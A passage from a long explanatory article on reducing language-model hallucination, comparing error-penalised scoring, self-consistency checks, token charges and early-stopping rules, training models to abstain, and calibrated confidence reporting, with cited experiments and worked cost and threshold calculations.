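| Claude Opus 4.5 | With check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

With a closed rubric, the check lowered every model's accuracy, by between 3 points (Opus) and 13 (Grok), so a developer who judged methods by accuracy would reject it. But it also reduced the share of wrong answers, which is the L = 0 score minus the L = 1 score, from 28% to 9% for Gemini, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok and from 30% to 20% for Opus. Leaving aside the compute it uses, the check is worthwhile if the harm of a wrong answer, relative to the benefit of a correct one, is greater than the number of correct answers lost per error removed. That number is about 0.23 for GPT-5, 0.3 for Opus, 0.4 for Grok and 0.53 for Gemini, so for all four models the check can be worthwhile even when an error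 does less harm than a correct answer does good.

With an open rubric, the check improved the score at every penalty, including zero. At a penalty of zero, the instructions forbid abstaining, so the model picks the better of its two answers. The gain of one or two points there comes from the second attempt rather than from abstaining.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero with a single answer, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. The models had instructions to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure at a penalty of 3, or 90% sure at a penalty of 9, but their negative scores mean that the share of their answers that were right fell below these thresholds.

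In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold in their instructions rose, but they didn't abstain enough. Smaller models may respond even less. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters did not, on average, abstain more when the stated threshold rose from 50% to 90%.

The check can make up part of the shortfall. At a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, GPT-5's closed-rubric results imply a score of about −0.83 with one answer (49% right and 44% wrong). With the check, the implied score rises to about zero (42% right and 14% wrong), because the penalty for the wrong answers cancels the credit for the right ones.

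### What the check costs

The methods in these comparisons use different amounts of computation. The check needs two complete answers and then a third call, in which the model judges whether they agree. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they used default settings and didn't adjust for cost.

*Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to their code, breaks down the $2,778.56 bill by model, which allows a rough estimate of the price per question. Each model answered every question twice under five conditions (no rubric and four stated penalties), so dividing its bill by the resulting 21,630 pairs of answers gives the cost of a checked answer. The guide doesn't separate answers from judging calls, so the extra cost compared with a single answer ranges from half of that cost, if judging cost nothing, to two-thirds, if judging cost as much as an answer.

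| Model | Bill | Cost per checked answer | Extra cost of the check | Gain at L = 1, open rubric | Extra cost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $826.18 | 3.8 cents | 1.9–2.5 cents | 0.09 | 21–28 cents |
| GPT-5 | $690.45 | 3.2 cents | 1.6–2.1 cents | 0.12 | 13–18 cents |
| Grok 4 | $949.52 | 4.4 cents | 2.2–2.9 cents | 0.04 | 55–73 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $154.40 | 0.7 cents | 0.4–0.5 cents | 0.03 | 12–16 cents |

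The last column is the break-even value of a correct answer, assuming a wrong one does equal harm. For GPT-5, the check pays for itself when a correct answer is worth more than about 13 to 18 cents. For Grok, the answer has to be worth three or four times that.

These estimates are for early 2026, and prices have fallen since. The estimates also average over all five conditions, although a model may reason for longer under some instructions than others. The scores have only two decimal places, so Opus's gain could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.04. Reusing stored responses where possible lowered the bill. The guide lists GPT-5.2 where the article lists GPT-5.

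As the previous section noted for GPT-5, stating the penalty brings part of the gain without a second answer, and it adds perhaps a few dozen tokens to the prompt. For Grok and Opus, it achieved as much as the check, which requires a second answer and a judging call. At L = 1, Grok scored 0.22 with one answer and an open rubric, against 0.21 with the check and a closed rubric, and Opus scored 0.14 both ways. GPT-5 and Gemini did better with the check, by 0.10 and 0.06. A fair test of the check would compare it with a single answer that had two or three times as many tokens for reasoning, and this experiment doesn't show which would score higher.

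### Unstated thresholds and hedged answers

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely include a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could therefore do well on open rubrics and still be too bold or too cautious in ordinary use, where it has to judge the stakes itself. They suggest that closed rubrics could test this skill if the penalties matched the likely harm of each error, but they recognise that this harm is hard to assess.

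Their scoring also has only three outcomes: correct, wrong and no answer. Some responses fit none of these well, such as a hedged guess ("I would guess September, but I'm not certain"), an answer that leaves out a doubtful detail, or a question about what the user meant. The preprint calls this a "false trichotomy" but defends it as an improvement on two outcomes.

The three outcomes work best for short factual questions like those in SimpleQA. For longer responses, the preprint suggests counting any text that contains a falsehood as an error. A thousand-word biography with one wrong date would then rank below "I don't know", though most readers would prefer the biography. The preprint accepts that counting degrees of error would be natural in such cases. Until a scoring rule does so, WildBench's preference for a flawed but useful response over an abstention is easier to defend than the preprint's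 criticism implies.

### From evaluation to training

The proof of Observation 1 identifies the response with the best expected score on a test, and the experiment tests finished models without changing their weights. The connection to training is therefore an inference. Developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by benchmark results, so a benchmark that rewards guessing should lead to models that guess. Kalai and colleagues write in their post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

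The inference is plausible, but OpenAI's models show that the pressure from benchmarks isn't decisive. GPT-5-mini is newer than o4-mini and abstains far more often on SimpleQA, which somewhat lowers its accuracy. OpenAI released it anyway, when most of the leading benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining.

In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala extended the argument, proposing that training after the next-word stage should also penalise errors more than "I don't know". He described the work as "entirely theoretical". The calculation in the first section partly supports his proposal, because it showed that GRPO with a binary reward discourages an abstention exactly as much as a wrong answer. But it didn't show that a ternary reward would teach a model to abstain on the right questions, which needs training experiments like those a later section covers.

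It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and scoring that rewards guessing, but do not separate them by experiment. It proposes separating them by comparing obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones, because a model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response differs between them.

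*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account. It argues that a language model never chooses between answering and withholding an answer but only computes the next token, so rewards can change the style of its output but can't stop it from generating. The premise is right, but "I don't know" is also a series of tokens, and training or instructions can make it more or less likely, as GPT-5-mini's response to the best-guess instruction shows. It is harder to make those words likely only on questions that the model would get wrong. GPT-5-mini did this to some extent, but the published results don't show which reward produced the behaviour.

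## The case for charging for computation and letting the model stop early

In both arguments so far, a response's score depends on how it ends, regardless of how many tokens came before. A third approach is to deduct a small amount, c, for every token, however the response ends. A model would then lose 4,000c if it abstained after 4,000 tokens of reasoning, but only 40c if it abstained after 40.

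### One price for every token

The idea is older than language models. In 1991 Russell and Wefald proposed a theory of rational metareasoning, which treats thinking as an action. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in a decision, minus the value of the time or energy used. An agent should stop thinking once no computation has a positive value.

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applied this theory to chains of thought. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) gives the resulting training reward, which in words is

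reward = log P(correct answer, with the reasoning) − log P(correct answer, without it) − γ × tokens

where γ is the price of a token. Suppose the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 80%. The gain is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.1, so at a price of 0.001 the reasoning is worth having if it takes fewer than about 2,100 tokens. Models trained on this reward reasoned briefly on easy problems and at more length on hard ones. But the reward has no term for abstaining. When reasoning doesn't help, the model saves tokens by skipping it and answering anyway.

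*The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the option of giving up on a question. It works out how a provider should divide a fixed total number of tokens among many questions to bring the greatest total benefit. In the solution, every token has the same price, called the shadow price, which is the extra benefit of adding one token to the total. Each question should receive tokens until another token would add less benefit than this price. If even the best allocation for a question would bring less benefit than its tokens cost at this price, the question should receive none, which the paper calls rational abandonment.

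For example, suppose the charge is 0.00005 points per token and a correct answer earns 1 point. A question with an 80% chance of success after 2,000 tokens incurs a charge of 0.1 points and earns 0.8 on average. One with a 30% chance after 30,000 tokens incurs a charge of 1.5 points and earns only 0.3 on average, so the provider should abandon it. Giving up is worthwhile here even without a penalty for errors, because the tokens are more useful on other questions.

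The CLEAR method uses a small model to predict how many tokens each question needs, then searches for the price at which total demand matches supply. When tokens were scarce, it was up to three times as accurate as splitting them equally among the questions.

Reasoning models don't seem to make this trade well by themselves. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave them whole exams, with the point value of each question shown and one token limit for all the reasoning, and found that they failed to ration their tokens. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) reports that point values only weakly affect how models divide a shared budget. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to train models to ration tokens, where they can deliberately skip one problem to save tokens for later ones.

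### How a token charge moves the threshold

A charge for tokens also changes how confident a model should be before it answers. The formula below is an illustration that extends the basic threshold, and none of these papers uses it in this form. Let n_answer be the number of tokens the model still has to generate if it answers, and n_abstain the number if it abstains. Answering then scores better on average when

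p > (a + L + c(n_answer − n_abstain)) / (1 + L)

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one (L = 1), abstaining scores zero (a = 0), and each token deducts 0.00005 points (c = 0.00005). Without the token charge, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 0.5. If a hard problem needs 4,000 more tokens to answer but only 40 to abstain, the extra 3,960 tokens deduct 0.198 points and raise the threshold to 1.198/2, or about 0.60. A model with a 55% chance of being right should then abstain, though it would have answered without the charge.

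The charge favours whichever response is shorter, even if it is wrong, so it can also encourage guessing. Suppose the question asks for an obscure date. The model can guess in 20 tokens, but needs 1,000 to go through what it remembers and establish that it doesn't know. Guessing saves 0.049 points, which lowers the threshold to about 0.48.

This problem is most serious under a binary reward, where wrong answers carry no penalty. With L = 0, the charge raises the threshold on the 4,000-token problem from 0 to about 0.20, but a model whose chance of success is below that threshold need not abstain. It could instead stop reasoning and guess in 20 tokens, which incurs a smaller charge than a 40-token abstention and might be right. Even with a token charge, the developer has to score abstentions above wrong answers to get an abstention instead of a quick guess.

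The size of c depends on what an answer is worth. At the invented price used earlier, $10 per million tokens, a c of 0.00005 means that a correct answer is worth 20 cents. If the answer were worth $2, c would be a tenth as large and the threshold on the 4,000-token problem would be about 0.51. Lower token prices also reduce c, so if we count only the bill, the charge will often hardly matter. It matters more when a provider is short of capacity, because the shadow price then reflects the value of using the tokens on other questions.

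### Deciding again as the reasoning continues

In the formula, p is the model's chance of being right after the remaining reasoning, which may be much higher than its chance if it answered immediately. The formula treats the choice as final, but a model that starts on 4,000 tokens of reasoning can stop after 1,000.

Return to the model with a 55% chance of success. Committing to all 4,000 tokens would earn it −0.10 points on average, while abstaining now earns roughly zero. But suppose 1,000 tokens are enough to see whether its approach works. Half the time its chance of success rises to 90%, and the rest of the time it drops to 20%. If the model finishes in the good case and abstains in the bad one, its average score is

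−0.05 + 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.27

where 0.05 pays for the first 1,000 tokens and 0.65 is the average score from finishing in the good case. The model should continue, even though 55% is below the threshold of 0.60. That threshold is right only for a model that can't change its mind later.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) proves a general rule for systems that refine an answer in steps of equal cost. At each step, the system should ignore the cost of past computation and compare the value of stopping now with the best value available at any later step, minus the cost of getting there. A system that considers only the next step can stop too early. If an answer is worth 0.2 now, 0.2 after one more step and 0.9 after two, and each step costs 0.05, taking one step lowers the net value to 0.15, but taking both raises it to 0.8.

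The threshold also falls as the model gets closer to an answer. With 1,000 tokens left instead of 4,000, it is about 0.52. A model should therefore be quicker to abandon a problem it has just started than one it has nearly finished.

### Stopping when success becomes unlikely

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) formalise abstaining partway through a response. They add an action to the model's vocabulary that ends the response and passes the question to a fallback, such as a human or a stronger model. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and *a* for an abstention, where 0 < *a* ≤ 1. The basic confidence threshold is therefore *a*.

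After each token, the value function gives the reward the model can expect if it continues without abstaining. A correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the value is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the question and the text so far. The rule is to abstain as soon as this probability falls below a, the reward for abstaining. If a is 0.3 and the probability goes from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.25, the model stops at 0.25, because abstaining earns 0.3, which is more than the 0.25 it can expect from continuing.

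The value function concerns the model's final answer, not the one it currently favours. Davidov and colleagues contrast this with earlier rules that check intermediate answers, which the model may later correct or make worse.

If the value function is known exactly, the dynamic rule provably never does worse on average than the same model without abstention, and does strictly better if the value can ever fall below a. Under the same assumption, it also does at least as well as a rule that decides from the question alone, because it makes the same check at the start and then keeps checking.

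The guarantee is weaker against a rule that waits for a fixed position, such as token 100, because some responses recover before then. Suppose a is 0.4 and the chance of success has fallen to 0.3 by token 20. By token 100, it rises to 0.6 in half the cases and falls to 0 in the rest. The dynamic rule stops at token 20 and earns 0.4. The fixed rule earns 0.6 when the response recovers and 0.4 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.5. Davidov and colleagues call this advantage the option value of waiting. Their rule is certain to match the fixed one only if it never stops before that position, or if low values don't recover by then.

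They also prove that no policy can beat their rule, but only for a base model that already earns the highest possible reward on every question. Such a model is always right when a correct answer fits within the token limit, and never right otherwise. It would identify at the start which questions to decline, so it would never need to stop partway.

Their reward has no charge for tokens, so it doesn't favour stopping early, and any saving is a by-product. An abstention earns the same reward, a, at token 50 as at token 5,000. A model with an exact value function could therefore reason to the end, when it knows most about its chances, and only then choose whether to answer or abstain. On average it would score at least as well as a model that stopped sooner. Stopping early can raise the score only if there is a charge for tokens. In the example above, waiting gains 0.1 points per question, so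 at a charge of 0.00005 points per token, stopping early would score higher only if waiting used more than 2,000 extra tokens per question on average.

Davidov and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that continuing to work on a nearly solved question is worthwhile even at moderate confidence, and suggest letting the abstention reward vary with the state of the response. A token charge would have a similar effect, because the remaining charge shrinks as the model approaches an answer. The system would then have to predict how many tokens remain as well as the chance of success.

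*OS-Pruner* (2026) learns when to stop reasoning from a reward that balances accuracy against the number of tokens used. It shortened reasoning on mathematics benchmarks by 20–60% with little loss of accuracy. However, it has no option to abstain, so it must give an answer when it stops.

### Reading the chance of success from inside the model

Nobody knows the exact value function, so Davidov and colleagues estimate it with a probe, a small neural network that takes as input the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next token. They let the model finish many responses, mark each one right or wrong, and train the probe to predict that mark from the hidden state at every token. If 30% of the responses that reach a given state end correctly, the best prediction for that state is 0.3. Training the probe doesn't change the model, and the probe is small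 enough to add almost no computation to a response.

They tested it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini, with two sets of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, which contains school problems, both models were right nearly 90% of the time without abstaining. When they abstained on 90% of the problems, their selective accuracy rose to 99%. OlympiadBench has competition problems and leaves more room for improvement:

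| OlympiadBench result | Phi-3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no abstention | 16% | 43% |
| Selective accuracy at 90% abstention, probe at every token | 64% | 91% |
| Same, best method that decides from the question alone | 34% | 69% |
| Same, best method that decides at token 100 | 33% | 75% |

The probe picks out good answers well, but 90% abstention loses many of them. Out of 100 problems, Qwen would answer 10 and get about 9 right, compared with 43 if it answered them all. It gives up about 34 correct answers to avoid about 56 wrong ones. If wrong answers aren't penalised, as in the paper's reward, and token use is left aside, this is worthwhile only if an abstention is worth at least 0.38 of a correct answer. For Phi-3, which loses about 10 correct answers and avoids about 80 wrong ones, the figure is 0.11. Whether an abstention is worth that much depends on who or what handles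 the problem instead.

Deciding whether to abstain from the question alone saves the most tokens, because the model never starts reasoning on the questions it declines. Stopping partway through the response kept 63–86% of that saving when the model abstained on 10% of questions, and 92–95% when it abstained on 90%. Most of the saving remained because the rule abstained early, on average in the first half of the response and, at the 90% rate, in the first 15%.

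In Davidov and colleagues' experiments, selective accuracy rose as the models abstained more. A higher abstention reward makes them abstain more, so the results suggest that it raises selective accuracy, although Davidov and colleagues write that a lower reward does. A higher reward also reduces coverage.

### How accurate the probe has to be

A developer can reach a chosen abstention rate by moving the cut-off until the desired share of responses falls below it, so the probe only has to rank responses correctly. When cut-offs were set on one half of the test problems, the abstention rate on the other half differed from the intended rate by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

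A token charge also requires calibrated estimates, because it sets the threshold as a probability, such as 0.60. Davidov and colleagues found that their probe's estimates were miscalibrated in every setting and had to correct them before comparing rewards. Without this correction, a system could rank its responses perfectly and still stop at the wrong point.

They also added random noise to the estimates to test how errors in the ranking affect the results. Noise as large as the normal spread of the estimates lowered selective accuracy on GSM8K by 1–2 points, and twice as much noise lowered it by 7–9 points. Results on OlympiadBench were more sensitive to noise. A probe trained on one set of problems also worked on the other, which suggests that it had learned more than the quirks of one dataset. But both sets contain mathematics, so this is little evidence of how well a probe would work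 on history or medicine.

### Stopping when the model expresses doubt

*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the text of the reasoning instead of hidden states to decide when to stop. The method is aimed at ill-posed questions, which lack information needed to answer them. Models often write phrases such as "without the details" while reasoning about these questions, and then answer anyway.

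The list of 102 phrases came from comparing reasoning about 400 school mathematics problems with reasoning about the same problems with some of the information removed. A program counts these phrases as the model writes and checks every 250 tokens whether there are too many.

One of their two rules, called Renewal, compares the count with its usual level. If N expressions have appeared by token t, the test statistic is

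Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³)

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the gaps between expressions on well-posed questions. Suppose both are 500 tokens. By token 2,000 the program would expect 4 expressions, and if it has found 9, Z is 2.5. With eight checks and a target of at most 5% false stops, the limit is about 2.49, so the model stops.

The other rule, Maxwise, doesn't assume any particular pattern of gaps. It records the peak density of doubtful expressions (their number divided by the tokens so far) in each of a set of responses to well-posed questions. With 199 such responses and a 5% target, the limit is the 190th-lowest peak. If a new well-posed question resembles the old ones, its response's peak is equally likely to have any rank among the 200, so it exceeds the limit at most 5% of the time.

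Neither rule needs examples of ill-posed questions from the area where the developer will use it. Both also work on a model that the developer can't open up, as long as its reasoning is visible. Xie and colleagues set the limits on school problems, then tested 12 reasoning models on four sets of mathematics questions. The table compares Maxwise with a plain limit on length:

| Test set | Length limit: well-posed stopped | Length limit: ill-posed stopped | Maxwise: well-posed stopped | Maxwise: ill-posed stopped | Maxwise: tokens saved on ill-posed |
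|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 4.5% | 32.2% | 5.4% | 70.9% | 63.3% |
| UMWP | 0.6% | 8.6% | 5.5% | 48.7% | 41.1% |
| MiP | 20.7% | 61.5% | 3.2% | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| MMLU (mathematics) | 12.9% | 39.9% | 2.6% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

Response length is a poor guide to whether a problem has an answer, because it also depends on the kind of problem. Maxwise did worst on UMWP, where many responses ended before the first check at 250 tokens.

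Even a low rate of false stops can be a problem if ill-posed questions are rare. Suppose they make up 50 of every 1,000 questions. At the MMLU rates, Maxwise would stop about 38 of them and 25 of the 950 well-posed questions, so about two in five of its stops would be mistakes. Some of those 25 questions would have ended in a wrong answer anyway, which reduces the loss.

Xie and colleagues also tested a hidden-state probe on two 14-billion-parameter models. It worked on questions like those used to set its limit, but it stopped the models on 31–41% of the well-posed questions in MiP and MMLU, compared with 3–6% for Maxwise. This is some evidence against relying on probes for unfamiliar kinds of questions. It doesn't directly contradict the results of Davidov and colleagues, whose probe predicts whether an answer will be right rather than whether a question is ill-posed.

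The two methods also suit different kinds of abstention. Counting doubtful phrases won't catch the errors a model makes when it reasons confidently about a well-posed problem, but the probe might.

### Training the model to give up by itself

A developer could instead train the model to stop without an outside monitor. Another paper with the main title *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used a ternary reward of 1, 0 and −1 with no token charge. The models rarely refused, so the reward alone had few refusals to reinforce. The researchers therefore copied every failed attempt in training, kept the reasoning, and replaced the wrong answer with an admission of failure and a short account of the progress made.

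The training task was to combine a list of numbers to reach a target value. On the hardest version, which used eight numbers, Qwen3-8B's responses averaged 6,156 tokens, compared with 7,042 for a model trained without the copied attempts. On GPQA, a science exam that wasn't part of the training, responses became 25% shorter and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. On a mathematics competition, responses became 16% shorter and accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

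So rewarding abstention can save tokens even when the reward ignores length. In the models' ordinary behaviour, confident failures ran two to three times as long as refusals, so replacing failures with refusals probably lowered the average length. But a reward of 0 for every refusal doesn't favour early refusals over late ones, and the copied attempts contained all the reasoning that led to the failure. Penalising length during training might make models prefer early refusals, but with side effects.

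### Problems that recover late

The main risk of stopping early is that the model was about to succeed. Wan and colleagues found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as the number of tokens increases, staying near zero up to some length, then rising sharply and levelling off. Before accuracy rises, a hard problem that the model will solve looks much like one that it won't.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that stopping rules based on a model's trial answers often end its reasoning while it is still correcting itself. A model can give the same wrong trial answer several times in a row while it explores the problem, and this repetition looks like a settled conclusion. By contrast, *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that wrong responses tend to keep getting longer and that further reasoning late in a long response rarely reverses an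 early error. Its method therefore cuts off renewed deliberation, but only near the token limit.

An accurate value function would account for late recoveries. If three in ten responses recover from a certain point, the value there is 0.3, however bad the current answer looks. This is an advantage over rules that check trial answers. But the probe's training data must include such recoveries, and whenever the value is below a, the rule still stops the responses that would have recovered.

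### Results on newer models

The models that Davidov and colleagues tested date from 2024, have at most 7 billion parameters and write fairly short solutions. When they abstained on 60–80% of problems, they did so after an average of 16–34 tokens. Current reasoning models can write thousands of tokens, so stopping early can save more computation, but a model also has more time to recover from mistakes.

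*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audited ten stopping methods on five newer models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters. It counted the tokens used to decide when to stop as well as those in the response. All the methods gave an answer once they stopped, so stopping too early could produce a wrong answer where an abstaining system would have said "I don't know".

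Stopping too soon was the most common failure for most methods. Two methods that rely on trained readings of hidden states did badly. R1-Qwen3-8B scored 77% on mathematics and science with full reasoning, but 55% with one of these methods and 29% with the other. The statistical method of Xie and colleagues scored within about two points of full reasoning on all five models, but saved few tokens. Its design implies this, since the benchmarks consist of answerable questions, on which it should rarely stop early.

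Models may gain a lot from stopping at a better point. Nguyen and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on mathematics and science questions under 12 different token limits. When they used hindsight to pick, for each question, the smallest limit at which the model was right, its accuracy rose from 82% to 89% and it used fewer tokens. Some of that gain is luck, because the model gets 12 chances to answer correctly and many of the questions are multiple choice.

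More reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. After gpt-oss-20b reached a correct answer, later attempts on the same problem failed less than 4% of the time on the three mathematics benchmarks, but about 10% of the time on programming problems and on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. A stopping rule that assumes more reasoning never lowers the chance of success would let such a model run for too long.

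The stopping methods were weakest on factual questions, the focus of much of the debate about "I don't know". Qwen3.5-4B scored 52% on two factual benchmarks without reasoning, and about 46% with two of the methods, which also used more tokens. Programming was difficult too, partly because the first 20 tokens of a trial answer are usually imports and function declarations, from which it is hard to tell whether the code will work. For coding agents, which make a long series of edits, *Termination Lag* (2026) notes that many developers stop runs they predict will fail, but that recent studies question how well those predictions support the decision.

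## The case for stating confidence and leaving the decision to the user

The proposals so far need someone to choose an abstention reward or an error penalty before the model responds, but the right choice depends on what the answer is for. Suppose a model is 60% sure of the year a bridge opened. That is good enough for a journalist who will check the date anyway, but not for an editor who will print it unchecked. "I don't know" would deprive the journalist of a useful lead, and an answer with no stated confidence might mislead the editor. If the model gives the year and adds "60%", each can apply their own confidence threshold. So can a program that sends doubtful questions to a search engine or a stronger model.

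In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue for stating confidence as a third option between answering and abstaining. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable warning doesn't count as one. This definition doesn't make any answer more accurate, but it shifts attention to whether the model warned the reader.

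The main argument for stating confidence and leaving the decision to the user is that models can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to abstain without withholding many right answers. A common measure of this ability is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Published results for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with well-calibrated confidence and an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still meant withholding about 28% of them.

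Yona and colleagues write that this trade-off disappears once the model expresses its uncertainty, but that is true only for people who can use a doubtful answer. Someone who needs an error rate of 5% loses the same 52% of correct answers whether the model withholds them or the user ignores them. Everyone else benefits because they no longer have to accept a threshold chosen for the strictest user.

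Yona and colleagues want a model's stated confidence to reflect how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again, which they call faithful uncertainty. This is easier to achieve than matching the facts, because it depends only on the model. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) tries to train for it. But a confidence threshold should be applied to the chance that the answer is right, and a model that would give the same wrong date every time can be faithfully certain of it. Yona and colleagues call these cases honest mistakes, and think that only more knowledge will fix them.

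### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to estimate its chance of being right. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950.

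Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model claims 100%, it earns 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.40. If it claims 50%, it earns 0.75 or −0.25, for an average of 0.45. If it honestly claims 70%, it earns 0.91 or −0.49, for an average of 0.49, and no other claim does better. In general, for an answer with probability p of being right,

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

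The second term is zero when q equals p, so for any given answer the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. The remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model has no reason to pick a worse answer just because its chances are easier to judge.

The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Some other scoring rules fail even with this term. The logarithmic score also favours honest confidence, but under it an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

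RLCR has no separate score for abstaining. If a grader treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, it would score 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, would score 0.01 on average. Guessing still scores higher than abstaining, but by far less than under a binary reward, where the same guess averages 0.1, and the stated confidence lets the user see that it is a guess.

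Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by stated confidence.

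| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
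| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lost almost no accuracy, and its confidence matched its accuracy much more closely. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article from the researchers' own university, reports a reduction in calibration error of "up to 90 percent". That matches the HotpotQA result, but on the unfamiliar datasets the error fell by a little over half compared with RLVR, to 21 points, which is still large for anyone who wants to apply a confidence threshold.

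The AUROC figures are less encouraging. RLCR scores 0.68 or 0.69, so it separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as the simulated model that had to withhold half of its correct answers. In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR matched the calibration of a separate classifier but had a lower AUROC (0.67 against 0.78). The classifier is a second large model, so training and running it takes extra compute. A short round of training on examples of uncertainty analysis raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 as well, but accuracy on unfamiliar subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

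### What the confidence report costs and what it can buy

On HotpotQA, RLCR's responses averaged 249 tokens. When the researchers told the same model to skip its uncertainty analysis and just state its confidence as a number, the average fell to 113 tokens and the calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The analysis takes about 136 tokens, or 0.14 cents at the hypothetical price of $10 per million. That more than doubles the length of these responses, but it would add only about 3% to a response with 4,000 tokens of reasoning. Most of the improvement in calibration over RLVR came from the reward rather than the analysis, since prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty in the same way only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34.

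A bigger drawback is that the model states its confidence only after it has finished reasoning. By the time a user rejects an answer given with 20% confidence, the model has already done all the computation behind it, whereas a model that stops early can avoid some of that. Stating confidence lets the user set the threshold, but it doesn't save computation on questions the model can't answer.

Stating confidence can make better use of computation when a model answers the same question several times. The usual method is to take the most common answer, but each response's vote can instead be weighted by its stated confidence. Suppose three responses give one answer with confidences of 20%, 30% and 20%, and two give another with 80% and 70%. A simple majority vote picks the first answer, but the weighted vote picks the second by 1.5 to 0.7. Damani and colleagues found that weighted voting beat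 simple voting on average across their seven datasets, and also beat picking the single most confident response.

Repeated sampling also shows that RLCR can still produce inconsistent confidences. If only one of several answers can be right, the confidences in them should add up to at most 100%. RLCR's came close to this on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets. The model could be confident of two contradictory answers in separate responses, and a user who saw only one of them could not tell.

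### Getting there by prompting

Most users can't retrain a model. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes only the prompt, which asks the model for its confidence, states the score for each outcome, and adds five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." In the main version, a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention scores 0.4, so answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being correct is above 70%. Whenever the model abstains, a second prompt asks for its best guess, which shows whether the abstention avoided an error or withheld a correct answer.

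They compared this with a simpler method, in which a program ranks answers by stated confidence and keeps the top ones. Both methods answered the same share of questions from PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts:

| Model | Coverage | Selective accuracy, I-CALM | Selective accuracy, confidence ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 64.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
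| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 48.5% | 42.9% |

Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved the quality of abstentions by an average of 28.7%, measured by a score that combines the share of errors avoided with the share of correct answers kept. The score fell 8% for GPT-5 mini, but rose 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three. For GPT-5 mini, collecting the model's confidences and letting a program decide whether to abstain worked better.

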